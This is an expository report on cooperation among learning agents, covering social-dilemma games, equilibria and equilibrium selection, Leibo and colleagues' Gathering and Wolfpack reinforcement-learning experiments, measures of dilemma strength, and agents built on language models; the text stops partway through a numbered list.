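# Cooperation among learning agents, from reinforcement learning in social-dilemma games to language-model agents

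## Social dilemmas, equilibria and the two kinds of agent

Researchers study cooperation among learning agents by placing several artificial agents, each adapting to its own experience, in situations where private and common interests conflict. From about 2017, computer scientists did this with neural networks in small video-game worlds. The networks received an image, responded with simple movements such as a step or a turn, and learned by trial and error. Later, part of the same community, notably the group around Joel Leibo at Google DeepMind, turned to agents built on language models. In both lines of work, researchers ask whether the agents come to cooperate, and they take their vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide.

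### Payoffs that make a dilemma

The simplest model of such a situation is a matrix game. Two players simultaneously make one choice each, here "cooperate" or "defect", and a table gives the payoffs. If the players' positions are interchangeable, the table needs only four numbers. Each player gets R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff).

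Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call a matrix game a social dilemma when the four payoffs meet these conditions:

1. R > P: both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player does better cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other, which would earn each player (T + S)/2 on average.
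4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition gives players a reason to defect. If T > R, a player gains by exploiting someone who cooperates, a motive Leibo and colleagues call greed. If P > S, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, a motive they call fear. This report follows *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* in using these words strictly for the payoff differences T − R and P − S, with no psychological meaning.

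Three games cover the possible combinations. The payoffs below are the ones Leibo and colleagues used; the last two columns follow by subtraction.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | cooperator 0, defector 4 | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 each | cooperator 1, defector 4 | 0 each | 1 | −1 |
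| Stag Hunt | 4 each | cooperator 0, defector 3 | 1 each | −1 | 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both greed and fear. Chicken contains only greed. A player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst result for both players, as when two drivers head for each other and neither swerves. Stag Hunt contains only fear. A hunter gains nothing by abandoning a partner who stays, but he catches nothing if he stays and his partner leaves.

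### Equilibria, and what repetition adds

An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. A policy is a player's rule for choosing what to do; in a matrix game, it is just a choice, or a probability for each choice. One can find the equilibria of a small game by checking, for each cell of the table, whether any player would do better by switching alone.

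In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting as well. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

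Chicken, by contrast, has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In each, one player defects and earns 4 while the other cooperates and earns 1. Neither gains by switching, because the defector would drop to 3 and the cooperator to 0. Mutual cooperation is unstable because either player can again move from 3 to 4 by defecting, and mutual defection is unstable because either can move from 0 to 1 by cooperating. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates half the time. Cooperating and defecting then both earn 2 on average, so neither player gains by changing the odds, and both defect one time in four. The Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) illustrates the same structure with two countries that may mobilise over a disputed territory, where the randomising equilibrium carries a standing risk of war.

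In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, because a player who departs from either one alone loses 1. The outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects are not, since either player would gain by switching. There is again a mixed equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability one half, and here one half is also the threshold above which cooperating is the better reply. A player who thinks the other is more likely than not to cooperate should cooperate, and one who thinks the opposite should defect. In Chicken, a player should defect in the first case and cooperate in the second.

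Players can therefore fail to cooperate because no cooperative equilibrium exists, as in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, or because one exists but they don't reach it, as can happen in Stag Hunt. When a game has several equilibria, the question of which one a group ends up in is called the problem of equilibrium selection, which this report discusses later at length.

Repetition makes that problem much larger. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ, the discount factor, of the same payoff now. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* also interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. Let both players follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". A player who defects first gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses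 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The discounted loss is 2γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the gain when γ is above one third. Cooperation is then an equilibrium of the repeated game, although it is not an equilibrium of the single game.

The folk theorem generalises this. In the version in Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above that minimum is 1, because a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Permanent cooperation gives both players more than 1, so it can be sustained. So can an unfair arrangement in which both cooperate in two rounds out of three and the same player always exploits the other in the third, for averages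 of 10/3 and 2. The exploited player accepts this because the alternative is 1. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, and it needs no threat to sustain it.

A threat of endless punishment may not be credible if carrying it out hurts the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore require the players' strategies to be an equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, including after someone has deviated. The theorem still holds for two players, and it holds for more if the payoffs meet a condition that allows the group to reward those who punish. Whether the game has a known last round matters more. If it does, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin add that people nevertheless seem to cooperate in long finite games, which a little doubt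 about the other player's payoffs or rationality could explain.

Schelling, an economist, had noticed decades earlier that people can also create repetition by dividing one large exchange into consecutive parts. The Nobel Prize's account describes the same strategy in the black hamlet, a reef fish that carries both eggs and sperm. Mating pairs take turns laying a few eggs at a time, so that neither fish can take all the benefit and leave.

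With so many equilibria, an analyst cannot forecast the outcome. Macy and Flache (2002) point out in *Learning dynamics in social dilemmas* that the equilibrium concept makes no precise prediction about repeated mixed-motive games and explains little about how a population moves from one equilibrium to another. These limits are a good reason to study agents that learn.

### Learning from reward in a shared world

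In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Its policy maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor, γ, once for every time step of delay. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by default, so an apple a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an apple now.

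Their agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step the agent compares the estimate with what actually happened and shifts it part of the way:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and α sets the size of the correction. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether its low estimates were mistaken, so agents must explore. Leibo and colleagues started training with agents that acted entirely at random, then gradually lowered the share of random moves to one in ten.

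Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single agent in an unchanging world with finitely many states, given enough exploration and corrections that shrink at a suitable rate. A Markov game extends this framework to several agents. At every step each agent picks an action, and the current state and all the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A matrix game is the special case with a single state. Most of the work in this field adds partial observation, so that each agent receives only its own limited view. In the 2017 experiments that view was a colour image of 16 by 21 cells, and the agent chose among eight actions (four steps, two rotations, standing still and firing a beam). Since none of these actions is labelled "cooperate", Leibo and colleagues applied the payoff conditions to whole policies, comparing them by the total payoff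 they earn. They called a Markov game that meets the conditions a sequential social dilemma.

Their agents were also independent learners, meaning that each one learned from its own reward and treated its co-player as part of the environment. This is convenient, but it breaks the guarantee just mentioned. Suppose a learner's co-player in the Stag Hunt above cooperates 70 per cent of the time. Cooperating earns the learner 2.8 on average and defecting 2.4, so it drifts towards cooperation. If the co-player, which is also learning, then starts cooperating only 30 per cent of the time, the averages become 1.2 and 1.6, and defecting becomes the better choice. The rules of the game have not changed, but the same action in the same state now earns the learner a different average reward, and its old estimates are based on how the co-player used to behave.

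Theorists call such an environment non-stationary. The problem arises because the other agents are learning too. If they follow fixed policies, single-agent methods suffice, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that independent learners may fail to converge in theory but often do acceptably in practice. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still lists non-stationarity as a problem, and adds that it gets worse the less the agents know about one another's policies. Leibo and colleagues were untroubled by it because they wanted to describe what emerges when self-interested learners meet, and people in real dilemmas also face co-players who change. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), by Du, Leibo and colleagues, mentions a possible benefit, since the changing behaviour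 of others can push a learner off a mediocre policy it would otherwise have settled on.

These experiments descend from two computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. According to Tesfatsion (2003), in *Notes on Axelrod’s Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*, the first had fourteen entries, which met in pairs for 200 rounds, and the second had sixty-two, from entrants who knew the results of the first. Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, won both. Those programs followed fixed rules. In 1994 Littman proposed Markov games as the framework for several reinforcement learners at once, though he worked out only the case of two players with directly opposed goals, which, as he noted, leaves no room for cooperation. Two years later Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent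 reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, set Q-learners to play Axelrod's game. Every learner found the best reply to Tit-for-Tat, but all of them had difficulty against another learner, and those with longer histories and longer exploration did best. (Twenty-seven years later, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, proved that under broad conditions Q-learners in self-play arrive at a cooperative rule, "win-stay, lose-shift", which keeps the last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one.) Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues developed the deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-learner's table of estimates with a neural network and so can learn from images. Leibo and colleagues put two of these networks into one world, which gave this field its agents that learn from pixels.

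### Agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the preceding text. Its developers set its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by training it to predict an enormous body of mostly human writing, and usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. By itself, the model only produces text. To make it into an agent, a programmer writes a program that repeatedly describes the situation in words, prompts the model for an action, reads the action from the reply, carries it out, and includes the result in the next prompt. The language-model agent consists of both the model and this program, so changing the wording of the description can change the agent even when the model stays the same.

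The two kinds of agent differ most in where they adapt. A pixel-learning agent starts with random movements, and everything it comes to do about its co-players it does because rewards have altered its weights. A language-model agent normally plays with its weights frozen. If its play changes between round one and round ten of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the cause is that the text in front of the model now contains nine rounds of history. This is in-context learning, and it lasts exactly as long as the text does: delete the history and the model is back at round one. The payoffs, too, are only words in the description. No mechanism pushes the model towards higher ones, unless its training has already disposed it to pursue what the description tells it to pursue. (Researchers can also train a language model on the payoffs of a game, in which case it adapts in its weights like any other reinforcement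 learner.)

The two kinds of agent overlap somewhat. Some of Sandholm and Crites' learners had recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one move to the next and so can respond to a co-player's past moves without any change of weights.

Freezing the weights changes the problem that independent learners face. A language-model agent that responds to the record of play is formally like Tit-for-Tat in that it follows a fixed rule from histories to actions, though its rule is far more complicated and partly random. The rule stays the same even when the agent's behaviour changes from round to round. A reinforcement learner playing against it with access to the same history would therefore face a stationary environment, the case that Sandholm and Crites' Q-learners could handle. Two frozen language models playing each other may settle into a stable pattern, but no reward-driven learning has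 tested whether either could gain by departing from it, so stability alone is weak evidence of an equilibrium.

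## Cooperation as a property of a whole policy

In a matrix game, a player cooperates by picking the option marked "cooperate". People who share a fishing ground have no such option. A skipper decides when to sail, where to cast and when to head home, and it takes a season to see whether she has held back for the sake of the others. On this basis, Leibo and colleagues argued in 2017 that cooperation and defection are properties of policies rather than of elementary actions such as a step to the left.

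They listed five features of real dilemmas that matrix games omit:

1. Real dilemmas extend over time.
2. The labels "cooperate" and "defect" apply to policies that carry out a strategic decision.
3. Cooperation can be a matter of degree.
4. The parties decide only roughly at the same moment, so one can react to what the other is starting to do.
5. Each party sees only part of the situation and part of what the others are doing.

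Repeated matrix games already supply some of this, since Tit-for-Tat is a policy and a player can cooperate in seven rounds out of ten. But each round still offers two ready-made moves, so a player who decides to cooperate only has to choose that move. In a Markov game, an agent may have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to, and most of what was new in the 2017 results comes from that difference.

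### Turning policies into payoffs

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two disjoint sets of policies, Π^C for cooperation and Π^D for defection. A researcher chooses a measure α that scores each policy on some behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds, α_c and α_d. A policy π belongs to Π^C if α(π) < α_c and to Π^D if α(π) > α_d.

Let V₁ be the discounted total reward that player 1 can expect when play starts in state s and the two players follow given policies:

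$$V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_1(s_t, \vec{a}_t)\;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

One policy from each set gives four pairings, and so the four payoffs of a matrix game:

$$R = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C}\qquad S = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D}\qquad T = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}\qquad P = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D}$$

The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, for at least one starting state, these payoffs meet the four conditions that make a matrix game a social dilemma.

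Leibo and colleagues estimated these values because nobody can calculate them exactly for neural networks in a video game. They drew a cooperating or defecting policy for each player, let the policies play an episode, entered the rewards in the matching cell, and repeated this until the average rewards settled. They call the result an empirical payoff matrix. The technique predates the field, and *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces it to work from around 2001 on simulated markets, where researchers compared a handful of bidding and pricing strategies in games too complicated to solve on paper.

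### Gathering

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps, N_apple. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that is hit twice drops out of the game for N_tagged steps. Hitting a co-player earns no reward directly, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself until the co-player returns.

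Each agent received an image in which it was blue and its rival was red. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units used this image to estimate the value of each of the eight actions. Leibo and colleagues trained the agents for 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. They measured defection as the number of times an agent fired, relative to the time both agents were in play.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples regrew and how long an agent was removed after being hit. Agents became aggressive where apples were scarce or removal was long, and stayed fairly peaceful where apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training, and when later learning changed how often agents fired, it nearly always increased it. The researchers call the length of removal the "cost of conflict", but a longer removal doesn't deter firing, because it harms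 the agent that gets hit and benefits the agent that fires.

To build the payoff matrices, they took cooperative policies from environments with plentiful apples and short removals, and defecting policies from environments with scarce apples and long removals. They then played these policies against each other under every combination of apple supply and removal length. Some combinations were not dilemmas, and most of the rest had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents can defect out of greed, because they could remove a rival and take all the apples, or out of fear, because the rival could remove them. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

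An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Count the apples each agent collects in an episode, ignoring discounting for simplicity, and suppose the averages come out like this for the row player:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 200 | S = 60 |
| **Defect** | T = 260 | P = 110 |

Each agent collects 200 apples under mutual cooperation, more than the 110 it collects under mutual defection or the 60 it collects when exploited. Two cooperators together collect 400 apples, more than the 320 collected by a cooperator and a defector. Greed (T − R = 60) and fear (P − S = 50) are both positive, so these policies form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

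### Wolfpack

Wolfpack has two wolves and a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. The higher reward reflects the premise that two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers that might take it from a lone wolf. Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the ratio of the team reward to the lone reward, and measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture.

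That number rose with the group bonus and with the radius. The effect of the radius is harder to interpret, since a wider circle will contain the second wolf more often even if neither wolf changes its behaviour. The agents did learn to hunt together, though, in two ways that a payoff matrix would not distinguish. In some cases the wolves found each other first and then went after the prey. In others one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

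The researchers again drew cooperators from the environments that favoured cooperation (large radius, large bonus) and defectors from the opposite ones. Depending on the settings, the resulting matrices included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chickens and Stag Hunts.

### Patience, experience and network size

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the agents instead of their surroundings, starting with the discount factor. In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. This runs against the theory of repeated games, in which patience makes cooperation sustainable, but it makes sense in Gathering. Firing brings no immediate reward and benefits the agent only later, when the rival is gone, so an impatient agent has little reason to fire. Leibo and colleagues offer no such explanation for Wolfpack, where one might have expected patience to increase cooperation,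 since a wolf that waits for its partner also gives up an early reward for a larger one.

Leibo and colleagues also changed how many past steps the agent stores to learn from, from 100,000 to a million. More stored experience reduced defection in both games. They suggest that in Gathering it helps agents more in learning to dodge the beam than in learning to aim it, and that in Wolfpack it gives wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

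Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Payoffs alone cannot explain this difference, because both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network makes complicated behaviour easier to learn, and the more complicated behaviour is defection in Gathering but cooperation in Wolfpack. In Gathering, a peaceful apple collector can largely ignore its co-player, but an aggressive one has to track a moving target, line up with it and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf needs to follow only the prey, but a pack hunter also has to take account of its partner's position.

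The explanation fits the rules of both games, but Leibo and colleagues inferred the difficulty of each behaviour from those rules and from the outcome, and they report no separate measurement. One could measure the difficulty separately by training networks of different sizes to imitate fixed aggressive and peaceful policies and checking where the small ones fail.

The result also limits what these agents can model. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), describes the trained agents as an approximation to *homo economicus*, the rational agent of economics. The technical paper is more cautious and says the model covers only cooperation that arises by habit. The network-size experiment favours the cautious reading, because lacking the ability to aim would not make a fully rational agent more peaceful.

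### Whether a simpler model would do

Leibo and colleagues anticipated the objection that their games add detail without adding insight. They accept that a more realistic model isn't automatically better, and that if two models lead to the same conclusions, the simpler one is preferable. But they argue that the conclusions here differ. When Gathering and Wolfpack both yield a Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who studied only the payoff matrices would treat them as the same game, and would have no reason to expect a change in the agents' capacity to push cooperation in opposite directions in the two games. That person would also miss that agents must often learn what to do and how to do it at the same time, and that an agent may struggle to learn to cooperate effectively with a partner determined to defect.

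A matrix modeller could probably imitate the network-size result by lowering the payoff of whichever choice is harder. But the modeller would first have to run the sequential game to learn which choice is harder, and by how much. So the reply seems right to methodologists of either camp only in the limited sense that the sequential game supplies information the matrix has no entry for.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) provide further evidence for it in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. They put two agents on a 5 by 5 grid with a stag and two plants. Agents that reached the stag together earned 25 each, an agent that reached it alone lost 1, and a plant was worth 2. The episode ended once both agents had received a reward of some kind. They built eight versions with the same rewards, varying whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random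 places, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or wandered at random. In five versions the agents mostly learned to hunt together. In the other three, all with a wandering stag, they almost always collected plants instead.

To find out whether hunting was possible in those three versions, Yasir and colleagues first trained agents without any reward for plants, then restored it. These agents kept hunting and earned far more. The researchers then had both cooperating and defecting policies for each version, so they could estimate the matrices. In one version, the first player's payoffs were R = 10.76, S = 0.45, T = 1.95 and P = 1.93. Greed is therefore −8.81 and fear is 1.48, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. A player does better by hunting if it expects the other to hunt more than about one time in seven, yet agents trained from scratch did not learn to hunt.

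Yasir and colleagues also trained a single network that controlled both agents and received their combined reward, and it failed in the same three versions. A single network has no conflict of interest, so the failure must have come at least partly from the difficulty of catching a wandering stag. They estimated payoff matrices only for these three versions, so the comparison with the other five relies on all eight sharing the same reward rule. The result supports the claim that difficulty matters independently of payoffs, and it means that a low rate of cooperation alone is poor evidence of a dilemma.

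### How much depends on the researcher's choices

The definition lets the researcher decide what counts as cooperation, so each new game needs its own measure. Beam use is a natural measure in Gathering, and others have kept it. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas (2018)* reuses the game and again classes frequent tagging as defection. The same paper introduces a second game with an apple and a pear, in which a cooperator takes only the fruit it prefers, and a defector takes both whenever the reward exceeds the cost of moving.

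In the formal definition, α assigns a number to a policy alone, but how often an agent fires its beam also depends on its co-player. An agent that never fires first and always fires back would count as a cooperator beside a peaceful co-player and as a defector beside an aggressive one. This kind of reciprocity sustains cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but a count of shots cannot distinguish it from aggression. The matrix also leaves out policies between the two thresholds, though an agent might well do best with one of them.

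A more serious difficulty is that the policies come from training in other environments. An agent trained where apples are plentiful has had little need to dodge a beam. In a harsher setting, it may do badly because it is peaceful or because it is inexperienced, and the matrix cannot separate the two. In the invented example, an equally peaceful cooperator that is better at dodging might collect 130 apples against a defector, who gets 215. If the other two payoffs stay the same, greed falls to 15 and fear to −20, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken even though the rules of the game have not changed.

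These problems come partly from the general method. Wellman and colleagues stress that an empirical game is a model of the real one, that it usually covers only some of the possible strategies, and that its payoffs contain simulation error. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis (2016)*, a study of simulated trading, warns that a restricted set of strategies can lead to misleading conclusions, and uses a learning agent to search for strategies outside the set. The same check would be useful in a sequential social dilemma. If a new learner trained against a defector whose policy is frozen finds a policy that earns more than both P and S, the two-by-two matrix omits an important strategy.

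The matrix also assumes two players in interchangeable positions. *Fairness over Equality (2026)* keeps the 2017 definition but gives each agent its own payoffs, to cover dilemmas in which one agent has more to gain than the other. With more than two players, four numbers are not enough, because the reward for cooperating depends on how many others cooperate. Du and colleagues extend the definition to any number of players. *SocialJax (2025)*, a suite of test environments, applies a definition of this kind by plotting the average reward of cooperators and of defectors against the number of cooperating co-players. The plot shows at which levels of cooperation, if any, defecting yields more reward than cooperating.

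The definition is still useful, but "this Markov game is a social dilemma" is shorthand for a claim about a game and two particular sets of policies. Leibo and colleagues include the sets in their formal definition, though later authors often refer to the game alone.

### Measuring how strong a dilemma is

Greed and fear measure a dilemma's strength. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma (2024)* uses the same two quantities, which evolutionary game theorists call gamble-intending and risk-averting dilemma strength. Both depend on the unit of reward, so multiplying every payoff by ten makes a dilemma look ten times stronger. Rescaling the payoffs avoids this. *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games (2019)* uses rescaled strengths to place the three dilemmas, and the harmless game with neither greed nor fear, on a single plane.

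Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask instead how much the players would have to share before cooperation became the best choice for each of them whatever the others did. Suppose each of n players keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Player i then receives

$$R'_i = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

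The self-interest level, s\*, is the largest fraction of their own rewards that players can keep while still preferring to cooperate. A high value means a little sharing resolves the dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, suppose each player keeps a fraction s of its reward and gives the rest to the other. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 4s, so cooperating is better if s is below 0.75. Against a defector, cooperating yields 4(1 − s) and defecting yields 1, which gives the same limit. Each player must therefore give away at least a quarter of its reward.

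The same calculation gives two thirds for the Chicken and Stag Hunt payoffs introduced earlier. By this measure the Prisoner's Dilemma is the mildest of the three, even though it is the only one in which both greed and fear are motives for defecting. The number of motives is evidently a poor guide to how much sharing is needed to remove them.

In a Markov game, one has to estimate the self-interest level by training agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it for independent learners in three games. They first trained the agents without any reward sharing, adding players one at a time, so that the agents began with any selfish habits they had learned. Then they lowered s in stages and looked for the largest value at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they observed. They estimated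 s\* at between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest, a seven-player game with apples that agents can overharvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up, in which seven agents must keep a river clean for apples to grow. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent values a co-player's apple at about two fifths of its own in Commons Harvest and half in Clean Up.

These are rough figures from five training runs per game, and Willis and colleagues say that longer training or more runs might change them. The figures also depend on where learning starts. Agents that had previously trained only by themselves, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate even with a slightly higher s. The estimate is best understood as the amount of sharing a group needs to get out of a selfish pattern.

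Their third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma. Five agents collect mushrooms. A red one gives 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 divided equally among all five, and a blue one gives 3 divided among everyone except the eater. An agent gets more immediately from eating a red mushroom (1) than a green one (0.4), but over a whole episode even a selfish agent does better with green. Each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow, so as green mushrooms spread, the other agents eat them too and everyone receives a share.

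Agents that trained with all five players from the start never discovered this and ate almost nothing but red, while agents that met their co-players one at a time did discover it. From both groups, Willis and colleagues found that agents were generally better off choosing the cooperative policies, and that the group's total was highest with one defector among the five, which their definition of a social dilemma rules out. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total. A researcher who had seen only the first group's selfish choices and poor common result might well have diagnosed a social dilemma.

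Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, use the price of anarchy, which does not require sorting policies into cooperators and defectors. It is the highest total reward that any joint policy can achieve, divided by the total reward in the worst equilibrium. They call a Markov game a social dilemma if this ratio exceeds 1. In the single-round games above, it is 3 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 4 for the Stag Hunt and 1.5 for Chicken (counting the equilibrium in which players randomise), so the ranking differs again from that of the self-interest level. Willis and colleagues had objected in 2023 that such measures capture how much a group loses in a bad equilibrium but not how hard it is to reach a good one.

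Duque and colleagues applied the measure to InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors facing a hundred years of climate risk, which its developers had presented as capturing a social dilemma. With the default settings, the estimated price of anarchy was close to 1. The outcome hardly changed when the investors had environmental incentives so strong that they effectively ignored profit. When Duque and colleagues made spending on climate mitigation seventy times as effective, the price of anarchy rose and the incentives began to matter. They also ran a version with one company and one investor, where private and common interest coincide, and found that learners spent substantially more on mitigation only when it was at least about thirty times as effective as the default. The original simulation probably contained no dilemma because mitigation was barely worth the money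 for anyone.

Estimates of the price of anarchy still depend partly on training, however. The ratio compares the best joint policy with the worst equilibrium, and nobody can list all the joint policies or equilibria for a game of this size, so Duque and colleagues estimated it from what their learners found. If every learner misses a rewarding form of cooperation, as the agents trained together on the mushrooms did, the estimate can be near 1 even when much better results are possible.

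## How many small movements can select an equilibrium

In a game with several equilibria, the same payoffs can lead one group of learners to a good outcome and another to a poor one. Leibo (2025) illustrated this with three small games in a talk at MIT, *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, two players each pick A, B or C. They earn the same reward whenever they match and nothing when they don't, so it doesn't matter which of the three equilibria they reach. In the second, each player earns 1 if both pick A and 3 if both pick C. Two players who have settled on A would both prefer C, but a player who switches alone loses. The third game has two unfair equilibria, one where both pick A, which favors the row player, and one where both pick B, which favors the column player.

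All three games pose the problem of equilibrium selection. Leibo sees social progress as a series of shifts between equilibria, and he worries that a new technology could shift a society to a worse one. He also told his audience that game theory offers no way to predict which equilibrium players will select. The definition of equilibrium alone does not determine this, but game theorists have proposed several further criteria for selecting among equilibria.

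### Classical theories of selection

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among equilibria in 1988, payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is at least as good for every player and better for some. Risk dominance takes into account each player's uncertainty about what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where both make the choice with the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either. The two criteria can conflict in a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is always payoff-dominant but mutual defection may be risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten at first gave priority to payoff dominance in such cases, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995.

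Risk dominance selects an equilibrium in only some of Leibo's examples. Suppose his second game had only options A and C, and a mismatch gave both players 0. If the other player were equally likely to choose either option, C would earn 1.5 on average and A would earn 0.5, so C is both the better and the safer choice. In the first game, no option is safer than another. Risk dominance also doesn't select an equilibrium in the third game if the unfairness is symmetrical, with 2 for the favoured player and 1 for the other.

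Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* derived equilibrium selection from a population's history, without assuming that players reason about one another. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose the best reply to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time in the long run, and Young calls this equilibrium stochastically stable. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied a population in which successful strategies spread while random mutations keep disturbing it. An equilibrium is strict if any player would lose by leaving it. They proved that in symmetric two-choice games with two strict symmetric equilibria, a large population selects the risk-dominant one.

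Suppose 100 players are better off cooperating only if more than about 60 of them cooperate. If everyone defects, about 60 players must err at the same time before the others have a reason to cooperate. If everyone cooperates, about 40 simultaneous errors are enough to make the others defect. With an error rate of one per cent per player, the switch to defection is roughly 10⁴⁰ times as likely as the switch to cooperation. But both are so unlikely that over any realistic period the population stays near the equilibrium it reached first, so its starting point matters more than the long-run prediction.

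*Updating Valuations and Stochastic Dynamics on Coordination* (Fujiyama, 2007) brings these models closer to reinforcement learning. Its agents keep a valuation of each action and choose the action with the highest one. They raise that valuation if the payoff is above it and lower it if the payoff is below it. In games where the efficient equilibrium differs from the safe (risk-dominant) equilibrium, the safe one occurs more often.

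*Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) compares the solutions that several rival theories give for Stag Hunts with any number of players. Human players don't always follow Harsanyi and Selten's criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment in which both criteria favoured the same equilibrium, but only half the subjects chose the corresponding strategy.

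### From steps and turns to an equilibrium

In all these models a player picks a strategy directly. Leibo's earlier agents picked steps and turns. He told the MIT audience that their low-level motor actions, over long sequences, "would add up to" cooperation or to the selection of an equilibrium. He meant this as a description of the research programme, but the programme's papers contain the parts of an argument for it:

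1. A single step or turn has no strategic meaning.
2. Long sequences of steps and turns determine who gets what.
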